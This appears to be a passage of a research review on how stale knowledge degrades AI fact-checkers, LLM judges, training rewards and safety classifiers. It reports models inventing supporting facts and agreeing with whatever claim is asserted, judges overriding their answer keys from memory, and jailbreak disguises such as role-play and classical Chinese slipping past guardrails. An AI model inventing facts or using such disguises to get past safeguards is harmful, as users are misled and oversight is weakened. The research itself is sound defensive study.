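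The wording of a claim strongly affects how often GPT-4o invents facts. Guo and colleagues took 200 claims for which GPT-4o had invented support and reversed each one, so that a claim that an event had happened became a claim that it had not. GPT-4o still invented facts in 93% of its answers, and 57% of its explanations changed to agree with the reversed claim, so it seems to accept whatever a statement asserts. When the researchers turned the claims into questions, the share of answers with invented facts fell to 14%. The result for the reversed claims suggests that this improvement did not come merely from giving the model a second try.

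The models rarely warned that their knowledge might be out of date, mentioning their cutoff less than 30% of the time on average, although one model, Yi-large, did so more than 95% of the time. The paper reports these figures for claims from before each cutoff, where a warning matters less, so they may understate how often models give one when it is needed. By contrast, when PolitiFact journalists tested the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, it added a caveat about its September 2021 cutoff to almost every response. It still made a mistake, declined to answer or reached a different conclusion from the journalists in half of the 40 tests.

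### Why some tests find no decline

Other research on claims rated by PolitiFact found no drop after the model's cutoff. *GLOBAL-LIAR* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study by Hoes, Altay and Bermeo in which ChatGPT agreed with PolitiFact on about 68% of claims once the site's six ratings were merged into true and false. ChatGPT did about equally well on claims from before its cutoff and on those from the following ten months.

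*A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion using claims from the same site. ChatGPT scored 22,337 claims for truthfulness from 0 to 100. It gave 80 or more to 58% of the claims from its training period and 53% of the claims made after June 2021. PolitiFact's journalists rated 72% of the later claims "False" or "Pants on Fire", their two lowest ratings, and had rated the earlier claims less harshly. Li and colleagues inferred that ChatGPT had become too lenient and worse at spotting falsehoods.

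This is weak evidence of a decline, because the comparison is between overall distributions of scores, not verdicts on individual claims. ChatGPT was also lenient across all years, rating 67% of the claims true, whereas the journalists rated 31% true. Meanwhile, PolitiFact had begun to check more rumours from social media, most of them false. A checker that was equally lenient every year would make more mistakes as the share of false claims grew, even if its knowledge were up to date.

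Mirza and colleagues avoided that problem in their own test by using the same mix of statements before and after the cutoff. They gathered 300 statements from before September 2021 and 300 from afterwards, with each set half true and half false and divided equally among six regions of the world. All five versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the later statements. They estimated that the odds of a correct verdict roughly halved after the cutoff, which would lower a checker's accuracy from 75% to 60%. They counted "unclear" as a wrong answer, and the models gave it more often on later statements, so caution again explains some of this decline.

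*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages and found that accuracy rose after the cutoff, from 66% to 80% for GPT-3.5 and from 73% to 80% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. Its overall accuracy of 73% must exclude these, since it couldn't be right about 73% of the claims after judging only 57%. Refusals therefore didn't lower GPT-4o's score in this study, whereas they seem to have lowered it substantially in *RealFactBench*.

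Saju and colleagues suggest further reasons for the rise. Some claims made after the cutoff may concern older events, and companies may have fine-tuned their models on newer data. The models may also rely on a claim's style and plausibility. This would fit the finding that all five models did better on claims worded as opinions than on claims worded as facts. GPT-4o, for example, scored 79% on opinions and 65% on facts.

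Style and plausibility explain much of the apparent conflict between the results, because a checker can recognise many false claims without knowing anything about the event. For example, the *GLOBAL-LIAR* collection includes the false claim that the Russian government has required its male citizens to practise polygamy, which a reader can doubt without having seen any news. It also includes the false claim that the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team in protest at President Macron's comments about radical Islam. This one is plausible, so a checker needs to know what happened.

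Suppose that a checker is right about 90% of the easily recognised claims whatever their date. On the remaining claims it is right 70% of the time before its cutoff and 50% afterwards, which is no better than tossing a coin. If the easy claims make up half of the older set and 80% of the newer one, its accuracy is

- Before the cutoff: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80%
- After the cutoff: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%

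These numbers are invented, but they show how accuracy can rise while the checker becomes useless on claims that require knowledge. Such a shift is plausible because social media rumours make up a growing share of the claims on fact-checking sites. A stable score therefore doesn't establish that a checker can judge new events.

### Rejecting the unfamiliar or accepting the plausible

Missing knowledge can cause false alarms, in which a checker labels a real event as made up because it was absent from its training data, or misses, in which the checker accepts a made-up event that resembles real news.

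In tests on news, fact-checking models mostly err by accepting false statements. On statements from before the cutoff, each GPT version tested by Mirza and colleagues accepted 21 to 39 of the 150 false statements and rejected at most three of the 150 true ones. The true statements came from prominent newspapers that the models had probably read in training, so the models may reject true statements more often on later news. The invented confirmations in *CANDY* are also cases of accepting false statements, and some concern events after the cutoff.

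Guo and colleagues write that small models instead label most claims misinformation, but their results contradict this for at least one topic. Of the claims about culture, 79% were true, and Qwen2.5 7B judged 83% of the claims correctly. If it had labeled most of them misinformation, it could not have been right about more than 71%.

Models that check academic citations, by contrast, are prone to false alarms. In *HALLMARK*, models read a reference's details, such as its authors, title and year, and label it valid, hallucinated (fabricated or wrong in its details) or uncertain. *HALLMARK* compares results on papers from 2021 to 2023 with those on a newer set of 148 false references and 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the share of real papers that each model wrongly flagged.

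| Model | Cutoff | False alarms, 2021–2023 papers | False alarms, 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 or earlier | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 or earlier | 12.7% | 12.0% |
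| Claude Opus 4.7 | October 2025 or earlier | 7.2% | 7.3% |

GPT-5.1 also caught more of the false references in the newer set, 96% compared with 84%, but mainly because it flagged most of the references there. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recent references are false, roughly the rate the researchers consider realistic for a conference. At its rates on the newer set, GPT-5.1 would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 744 of the 980 real references. Someone would have to check all the flags by hand, and each false one would cast suspicion on an author who did nothing wrong.

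The data show more misses on news and more false alarms on citations, probably largely because the tasks differ. A prompt to look for fabricated references encourages a model to flag anything unfamiliar, much as BugBot flagged an unfamiliar model name. News claims are presented as assertions, which models tend to accept. The evidence for false alarms is stronger, because *HALLMARK* counts misses and false alarms separately on recent material, while the clearest counts for news cover only statements from before the cutoff.

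Reminding a model of its cutoff can reduce false alarms, but it can also make the model less willing to judge older references. *HALLMARK* added a note to the prompt telling models to answer "uncertain" if a reference might be newer than their training data. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate fell from 76% to zero among the recent references it still judged, but it also answered "uncertain" on 53% of the older ones, which it should have been able to judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" on 49% of the recent references and 9% of the older ones. The note barely changed the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

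### Results for models released in 2026

Three of the models in the citation test came out in 2026. GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate nearly doubled on the newer papers, even though many of them predate its August 2025 cutoff. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed. These two models may be better at allowing for gaps in their knowledge, or they may have seen the records of these papers in training. The researchers tested the second explanation by asking the models to name a paper's authors from its title. The results favoured the first explanation for Opus 4.7, but did not rule out the second.

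The two Claude models' scores also changed when the same test was repeated. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the older papers. In September, with the same prompt and settings, it wrongly flagged 15.4%. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 12.7% to 16.1%. Both changes are larger than the effect of the papers' dates, so small differences between models in this test mean little.

No published study appears to compare news claims from before and after the cutoff using a model released in 2026. The newest models in *RealFactBench* and *CANDY* date from 2025. A study of AI chatbots on PolitiFact claims, summarised in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, does not provide this comparison, because most of the claims were made well before the test and the study provides little information about breaking news.

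## What does a judge do when the answer key contradicts its memory?

An operator who knows that a judge's knowledge is out of date can put the current answer in the prompt as an answer key. The judge then only has to compare the answer it is grading with the key. This helps, but many judges still mark an answer wrong when it matches the key and contradicts what they learned in training. How often this happens varies widely between models. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers falsified the key.

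### An experiment with swapped keys

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen judges on questions from four public datasets. They used about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and PopQA (mostly "who" questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which sorts its questions by how often their answers change.

Each question had an original key, containing the dataset's own answer, and a swapped key, containing a wrong one. In a random swap, the wrong answer came from another question in the same dataset and was of the same type, such as a person for a person. For a question about the best goalkeeper, Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, replaced Gianluigi Buffon. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a wrong answer that sounded reasonable, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The researchers kept only swaps that contradicted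 the judges' memory.

GPT-4o then wrote two full-sentence answers to each question, one matching each key. Pairing the keys with the answers gives four cases:

| Key in the prompt | Answer to grade | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Buffon) | Buffon | Correct |
| Original (Buffon) | Joyce John II | Incorrect |
| Swapped (Joyce John II) | Joyce John II | Correct |
| Swapped (Joyce John II) | Buffon | Incorrect |

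The test defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the key, so a judge can get all four right without knowing anything about football. Accuracy with each key is the average over its two cases, and the measure of interest is

accuracy gap = accuracy with the original key − accuracy with the swapped key

A judge that always follows the key has a gap of zero. With the original keys, all thirteen judges scored at least 92% in the random-swap test. The table shows how many percentage points they lost with the swapped keys. Its last column gives the loss from plausible swaps on SciQ, where those swaps lowered scores the most.

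| Judge | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 48.0 | 19.5 | 27.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.6 | 41.1 | 13.6 | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7 | 42.3 | 15.0 | 23.3 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30.4 | 49.3 | 11.2 | 24.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 15.7 |
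| Qwen3 4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o's score fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. GPT-4o marked most answers wrong. It correctly rejected 85.5% of the answers that contradicted the swapped key, but it accepted only 14.0% of those that matched it. Its score is the average of these two rates, and a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. GPT-4o did use the key, but it seems to have accepted an answer only when its memory also supported it.

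Some judges made the opposite error. The thinking version of Qwen3 4B, which reasons at length before it answers, accepted 93% of the SciQ answers that matched the swapped key, but also 76% of the original answers, which contradicted it. If the swapped key stood for a new fact, GPT-4o would mostly err by rejecting current answers, while this Qwen model would mostly err by accepting outdated ones.

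Plausible swaps hurt every judge less than random ones did. GPT-4o's gap on FreshQA, for example, was 32.8 points with random swaps and 8.4 with plausible ones. Larger models were not reliably less affected, since Llama 3.3 70B lost more on SciQ than Llama 3.1 8B. Models trained to reason did better, and the difference was clearest between the two versions of Qwen3 30B.

### Evidence that memory is the cause

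The errors were most common where the judge's knowledge is likely strongest, as we would expect if memory causes them. The gap was much larger when the swapped key named a famous person than an obscure one. For example, one key listed Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, and a judge presumably knows enough about Johnson to rule that out. The gap was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which models probably learn less firmly.

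Lee and colleagues also read GPT-4o's reasoning in 50 cases that it had graded correctly with the ordinary prompt but wrongly when told to reason step by step. In all 50, it graded from memory instead of following the key. In one case, the key and the answer being graded both gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the key was incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the true answer and marked the matching answer wrong.

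Another of their tests is harder to interpret. The researchers collected questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original key, and used the judge's answer as the swapped key. The gap in accuracy between the original and swapped keys nearly disappeared. They conclude that judges can follow the grading procedure when the key agrees with their memory. But here the original key contradicted the judges' answers, so if judges always trusted their memory over the key, they should have done worse with the original key. Perhaps the judges knew little about these questions and were only guessing. The result fits a narrower claim, that a judge overrules the key mainly on things it has learned well.

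In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found a similar tendency in a small sample. They compared GPT-4o's grades on 50 answers with those of human graders, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Humans agreed with each other at 0.90 and with GPT-4o at 0.79. One question asked whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the key was "Yes". The answer matched the key but repeated advice from a doctored passage to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, which is understandable but breaks the grading rule.

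### Firmer instructions and step-by-step reasoning

Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o. The table shows the accuracy gap in percentage points.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| Firm instruction to use only the key | 34.1 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| Worked examples with swapped keys | 49.2 | 26.6 | 28.4 | 9.2 |
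| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 35.0 | 2.1 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 39.6 | 1.9 |

The firm instruction helped in every case but left most of the gap. Step-by-step reasoning increased the harm from random swaps on three of the four datasets (all but PopQA) and reduced the harm from plausible swaps on all four. Reasoning may give GPT-4o more opportunity to detect an absurd key, and may help it keep comparing the answer with the key when the key is merely wrong.

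The choice of standard prompt also matters. The baseline here was a template from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. With another widely used grading prompt, GPT-4o's gap for random swaps on SciQ was 74.3 points. An operator who chooses a common template without testing it could therefore make this problem much worse.

### Would a true update cause the same errors?

The largest of these numbers probably overstate the risk for an operator whose key is correct. The swapped keys were artificial and mostly false, and a judge that rejects "Joyce John II" is catching a real mistake. Real updates look more like plausible swaps, because one minister or record replaces another. On FreshQA with plausible swaps, GPT-4o still rejected 20% of the answers that matched the key, GPT-4.1 rejected 10%, and GPT-5 rejected none.

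Newer models also seem to handle true updates fairly well. In the German law test by Prior and colleagues, supplying the current statute corrected most of ChatGPT-5.1's errors, though the model was answering questions, not grading. Sun and colleagues give a reason for caution, although they tested claims far stranger than most news. They told GPT-5.2 to answer only from a supplied passage, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its memory than when the passage agreed with its memory.

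The accuracy gap was smallest for fast-changing facts, so the risk of error may be greatest when a long-stable fact changes. A judge may have learned the old answer from decades of text and never seen the new one. This is an inference, since Lee and colleagues did not test real changes to long-stable facts.

Research on how models use new information gives this inference mixed support. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that supplied text changed models' answers less easily for changing facts than for permanent ones, which counts against the inference. An earlier benchmark, MULAN, had found that changing facts were easier to update. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) ran each study's test on the other's data. Both tests supported MULAN's finding on the MULAN data, but MULAN's test gave mixed results on the DYNAMICQA data.

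Part of the reason may be that DYNAMICQA identified changing facts by counting Wikipedia edits, which can misclassify permanent facts, such as who directed a film, as changing. MULAN's data therefore seem the better evidence, and they support the inference. But these experiments used models with at most 12 billion parameters, and the models were answering questions, not grading answers.

### A current model and an old key

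Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Benchmarks Age* that the answer key of SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, still lists China as the world's most populous country. That was correct for a long time, but the answer is now India, so a judge that follows the key will mark a model wrong for giving the current answer.

Jiang and colleagues looked for such keys in five popular benchmarks. They used a language model to pick out time-sensitive questions, then searched the web for current answers in July 2025. They also collected answers from eight models, and another language model decided whether any two answers stated the same fact. They defined three measures, all as shares of the time-sensitive questions:

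- Dataset Drift Score: how often the key differs from the searched answer.
- Evaluation Misleading Rate: how often a model's answer matches the searched answer but not the key, so that the model loses credit for being current.
- Temporal Alignment Gap: how often the model matches the searched answer, minus how often it matches the key. A positive gap means that the model agrees more with the present than with the benchmark.

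The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest misleading rate on four of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 19.9% | +7.6 points |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 17.1% | +4.4 points |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 24.1% | +13.0 points |
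| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 23.1% | +15.6 points |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 22.1% | +14.9 points |

Two of the drift scores are probably mistakes. The scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions equal, to two decimal places, the paper's reported accuracy for Qwen2.5 14B on the same benchmarks. They also don't fit the other columns. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini matched the searched answer but not the key 17.1% of the time. Its alignment gap was 4.4 points, so it matched the key but not the searched answer 12.7% of the time. BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so wherever the key and the search differ, a model's answer must match one of them. The drift should be about 17.1 + 12.7 = 29.8%, and the other seven models' results give 26% to 28%. The same sum for Natural Questions gives a drift of at least 35%.

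Even correct drift scores would be a poor guide to a benchmark as a whole, because most questions are not time-sensitive. In the published reviews of the paper by Jiang and colleagues, one reviewer calculated that outdated keys affect 0.8% to 8.8% of each full benchmark. The highest figure is for BoolQ and drops to about 4% with the corrected drift. The authors replied that the harm falls on the time-sensitive questions, where models regularly lose credit for correct answers. Outdated keys barely change a model's overall score, but they can badly distort a comparison of how current two models are, because the model with the newest knowledge loses the most credit.

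BoolQ also includes supporting passages, some of which are outdated. Adding the passage moved GPT-4o-mini's alignment gap from +4.4 to −14.9 points, so the model followed the old text over its current knowledge. GPT-4o, by contrast, often rejected an answer key of a few words. A full passage may be more persuasive than a bare answer, although the two experiments used different models and tasks.

### Which side is out of date?

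Suppose a judge and an answer key disagree, one giving China and the other India. The disagreement looks the same whether the judge or the key is out of date, so an operator who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which one to update. Disagreements can also arise because the key was wrong from the start or because the two answers differ only in wording.

Dates help but can mislead. SelfAware came out in 2023 but includes questions from older datasets, so an answer key can be much older than the benchmark that contains it. A judge can also be out of date on events well before its training cutoff.

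A web search provides a third answer at low cost. Jiang and colleagues spent $49.53 on 798 questions, or about six cents each. But when people checked 105 of the answers found by search, only 89.5% were accurate. Errors at that rate could alone produce up to about ten points of apparent drift.

This ambiguity complicates the remedy Lee and colleagues suggest, which is to fine-tune judges on examples where the right verdict requires following the key against their own knowledge. Such a judge would handle a new key better, but it would also enforce a wrong key like "China" more reliably. It might be better for the judge to grade against the key and separately report when the key looks wrong, so a person can check it.

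### When an outdated judge supplies the reward

Judges also help train other models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An outdated judge could pass outdated knowledge on to a new model. No published study appears to have measured this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checkers' errors in training. The errors it describes include rejected formats, weak software tests, wrong labels and judges that accept empty answers, but not outdated knowledge.

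*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2023) warned that models used to score answers rely on fixed internal knowledge, and gave them tools such as search. *OpenReward* (2025) makes a similar argument about long answers that depend on up-to-date facts. Neither argument establishes how much harm an outdated judge does.

Experiments with other errors offer some clues. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added specific faults to a perfect checker of arithmetic answers. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the model being trained learned to avoid that format, and training was slower but ended at a similar accuracy. When the checker rewarded any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to almost zero.

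An outdated judge makes both kinds of error on the same question, by rejecting the new fact and rewarding the old one. The milder result for rejected answers may not carry over to this case, because the arithmetic model could put the same correct answer in another format, whereas a judge that treats "China" as the correct answer will reject "India" however it is worded.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a condition for when training goes backwards. It defines

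J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

In the paper's theory and its tests on programming tasks, a model improves when J is above zero and gets worse when J is below zero. When a question's answer has changed, a judge may accept the old answer and reject the new one. In that case, if every wrong answer the model gives is the old one, J = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. This suggests that training would push the model away from the truth on that question, even if the model improved elsewhere.

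The judge's overall accuracy could easily hide this. A judge that is wrong only about the 5% of questions whose answers have changed is still 95% accurate. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges with at least 92% accuracy improved the models they trained.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) ran the closest experiment to training with an outdated reward. They trained a mathematics model using its own mistakes as wrong answer keys. Its accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with correct keys when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Zhu and Kang attribute the drop to a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model easily earns rewards for errors it already tended to make.

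A judge could reinforce an outdated fact in a model trained on similar old text, because the model would readily state the fact and the judge would reward it. A newer model that has learned the new fact would be less likely to state the old one, but an older judge would still penalise its correct answer. No one has tested whether such penalties would make the model forget the new fact or only stop stating it.

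## How do safety classifiers fall behind new threats and updated models?

An outdated judge errs mostly on questions whose answers have changed. Safety classifiers also face attackers who keep looking for requests that get through. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly one classifier got worse. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, and fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the first month's data. When set to flag one harmless request in a thousand, the classifier missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, which is still a low rate but about 27 times the original.

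The real decline could be faster. The researchers drew most of the jailbreaks from just 76 texts on a sharing website and relied on users' votes to simulate how often people would have tried each one. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier and so did not adapt their requests to evade it.

Retraining the classifier every week on its own verdicts kept the miss rate at about 0.3%, without any new human labels. This worked because the jailbreaks in the collection changed gradually over the nine months. The researchers then tested the retrained classifier on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were not in the collection. Among the prompts that drew a harmful reply, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

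### New forms and new harms

A threat can be new to a safety classifier in form, as when someone disguises a request that the classifier would normally block. It can also be new in content, where the wording is ordinary but the classifier never learned that this kind of request is harmful.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, 100 harmful requests in plain English, and it blocked 72% of them. They then rewrote each request using three known disguises. Llama Guard blocked 50% of the requests in the first disguise, 20% in the second and 12% in the third. The underlying requests were the same, so the drop must come from the disguises. Even an older disguise can have this effect if the training data didn't cover it well.

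Piet and colleagues built a second detector to catch new disguises by testing what they do. It separates a suspected disguise from the harmful request inside it, attaches the disguise to ten other harmful requests, sends them to a language model and checks the replies. If the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm, it labels the disguise a jailbreak. This method caught 51% and 79% of the successful machine-generated attacks that the retrained classifier had mostly missed. But it depends on another classifier to recognise harmful replies, so it would presumably fail when the harm itself is new.

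### A guardrail followed through six updates

The August 2026 study of Sangfor's guardrail covers both kinds of threat. Ming and colleagues followed a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier that the company deployed on 30 March 2026. It was trained on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English. Over the next three months, Sangfor updated it six times, each time to address a threat that the existing version handled badly. Three of the threats were disguises: classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical notation. The other three were new kinds of harm: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling.

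The study scores each version by F1, which combines precision (the share of blocked requests that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier that blocks everything has perfect recall but poor precision, and its F1 depends on how much of the test set is harmful. The second column of the table gives this F1, calculated from the size of each test set.

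| Threat | Blocking everything | Original guardrail | After the update for this threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 69.8 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Territorial claims | 69.4 | 21.6 | 99.0 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 82.1 | 61.0 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 64.2 | 52.4 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 79.7 | 84.1 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 62.4 | 58.0 | 97.0 |

On four of the six threats, the original guardrail had a lower F1 score than a classifier that blocked every request. Its lowest score was 21.56, on territorial claims. Given the numbers of harmful and harmless requests in that test, this score means it caught at most about 23% of the harmful ones.

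The guardrail scored best on role-play, where it caught 97.38% of harmful requests, but it also blocked 66.87% of harmless ones. On gambling it made the opposite error, catching only 42.58% of harmful requests while blocking 17.79% of harmless ones. Ming and colleagues call role-play one of the oldest jailbreak techniques, so the training data probably included enough harmful examples for the guardrail to treat the style itself as a warning sign. Its training did not cover gambling as a category of harm. Making the guardrail stricter would have caught more harmful gambling requests but also blocked more harmless role-play.

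The original scores don't measure how often the guardrail failed on all of Sangfor's traffic, because the researchers built the tests largely from harmful requests it had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged. Not every case can fit that description, since the original version caught nearly all the harmful role-play requests, but the tests clearly concentrate on its weaknesses.

A larger model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same original data, did no better on territorial claims, scoring 20.3. Eight publicly available guardrails also did badly, and the best scored 27.1. Some of these failures may reflect differences in policy more than outdated knowledge. Sangfor's categories follow the rules of the country where it operates, and Llama Guard, which scored 0.9, may never have been meant to block such claims.

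### How Sangfor updates the guardrail

Each update begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm that the guardrail is failing on a certain kind of request. They describe the failure and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. They learn of new disguises for harmful requests from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. They learn of new harms mainly from customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting through. An automatic search also looks for conversations whose meaning is unusually far from the ten most similar training examples, and staff review them when at least 30 form a group.

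Language models then write about 4,000 new training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new disguise, such as classical Chinese, the models work out rules for rewriting requests in that style and apply them to both kinds of request, so the guardrail can't succeed by blocking everything in that style. For a new harm, the harmless examples cover the same subject, such as advice against gambling, so blocking the whole subject won't work either.

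The system next checks the examples' format and labels. It then has the deployed guardrail judge each example eight times to find the ones the guardrail needs to learn from. An example counts as hard if the guardrail is wrong even once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The system keeps all the hard examples and some of the easy ones, taking more easy examples from whichever class, harmful or harmless, the guardrail already handles better.

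Keeping some easy examples raised F1 substantially. For gambling, a guardrail trained on the hard examples alone had an F1 of 90.1, compared with 98.6 for the chosen mixture and 97.3 for all 4,000 examples. For role-play, the paper reports an F1 of 89.4 for hard examples alone, but this seems to be a mistake because it equals the recall in the same row. The reported recall and false-alarm rate imply an F1 of about 93.6. If so, adding easy examples raised F1 on role-play by about 5 points, not 9.

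Sangfor trains each new version from the base model on the examples kept from every round, which protects what earlier versions learned. It then tests the new version on the new threat and all the earlier ones. Sangfor deploys the version if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. If the version scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates more examples. In the remaining cases, the system adds reinforcement learning, which happened in two of the six updates. Staff take over if the process fails twice.

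### What the updates achieved

An update took 16 hours, or 24 with reinforcement learning, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The paper describes this as about a fifth of the time, but the saving could be as small as 40% (24 hours instead of 40). The count starts when staff begin to confirm a threat, so it excludes the time the threat went unnoticed.

Between April and June, the process closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, for which the language models couldn't write good enough examples.

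The guardrail retained what it had learned, scoring at least 96 on all six threats after the sixth update. It scored higher than the original on five of six general safety benchmarks and only 0.2 points lower on the other.

Updating the guardrail for one threat did little to prepare it for the next, though. Before the gambling update, three updates for other threats had raised its gambling score only from 52.4 to 60.0. Five updates for other threats had raised its score on mathematical notation from 58.0 to 68.7. A recently updated guardrail can therefore still be badly unprepared for the next threat.

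The researchers also reproduced three published attacks, one for each type of disguise, to check that the guardrail hadn't just learned the habits of Sangfor's customers. The reported F1 scores imply that the share of attacks it caught rose from 60% to 89%, 70% to 94% and 56% to 86%. These tests contained no harmless requests, so they didn't measure whether false alarms increased.

Sangfor has an interest in these results. Two of the authors work at the company, and the lead author did the research as an intern there. The researchers chose which six of the 15 threats to report in detail and described them as representative. They have released the test sets, so others can check the scores. The comparison with manual updates is harder to check because it depends on Sangfor's own working practices.

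### Why an anomaly detector missed two new harms

AdaptiveGuard tries to notice new threats without waiting for a person. It combines a small classifier, based on the early language model GPT-2, with a detector that flags unusual requests. The classifier turns each request into a list of numbers, f(x). The detector then measures how far those numbers are from the average for the classifier's safe training examples, and from the average for its unsafe ones:

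d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

Here μ is one of the averages and Σ describes how the training examples vary. This measure, called the Mahalanobis distance, gives less weight to differences in directions where the training examples vary a lot. If a request is further from both averages than almost all the training examples are, the detector treats it as new and triggers an update.

Yang and colleagues tested the detector on ten disguises, and it recognised 95.5% of the disguised requests. The classifier needed a median of two updates, each on a single example, to reach its best performance against a disguise.

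However, all ten attacks disguised known harms in new forms. The tests included no harmless requests in the same disguises, so AdaptiveGuard might have learned to block the disguises regardless of what they contained. Sangfor's original guardrail made this kind of mistake with role-play.

Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats. It did fairly well on the three disguises, with F1 scores between 92.5 and 94.5, but scored 18.8 on territorial claims and 70.1 on dangerous safety advice. Requests of these last two kinds looked like ordinary traffic, so they never triggered an update. For a similar reason, DriftGuard's overall measure of change missed a rise in attacks on people's identity.

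AdaptiveGuard's score of 70.1 on dangerous advice is higher than the original guardrail's 61.0, which seems odd if AdaptiveGuard never learned about the category. The gain may be a side effect of an update for another threat, because Sangfor's own guardrail rose to 71.3 on dangerous advice after its first update, which covered only classical Chinese.

This kind of detector can pick up some new content. It responded to the gambling requests, perhaps because they use distinctive words, and AdaptiveGuard scored 86.4 on them. Across the four threats it detected, the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples. Ming and colleagues still trained AdaptiveGuard on all the examples, so its scores on those threats are probably higher than if it had trained only on the flagged ones.

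Sangfor's automatic search compares requests by meaning, which should make it better at finding new harms expressed in ordinary wording. But the paper doesn't report how many new categories the search found, and it says such gaps are mostly found through customers. For now, the evidence favours keeping people involved in finding new kinds of harm, even if software does most of the retraining.

### When the watched model changes

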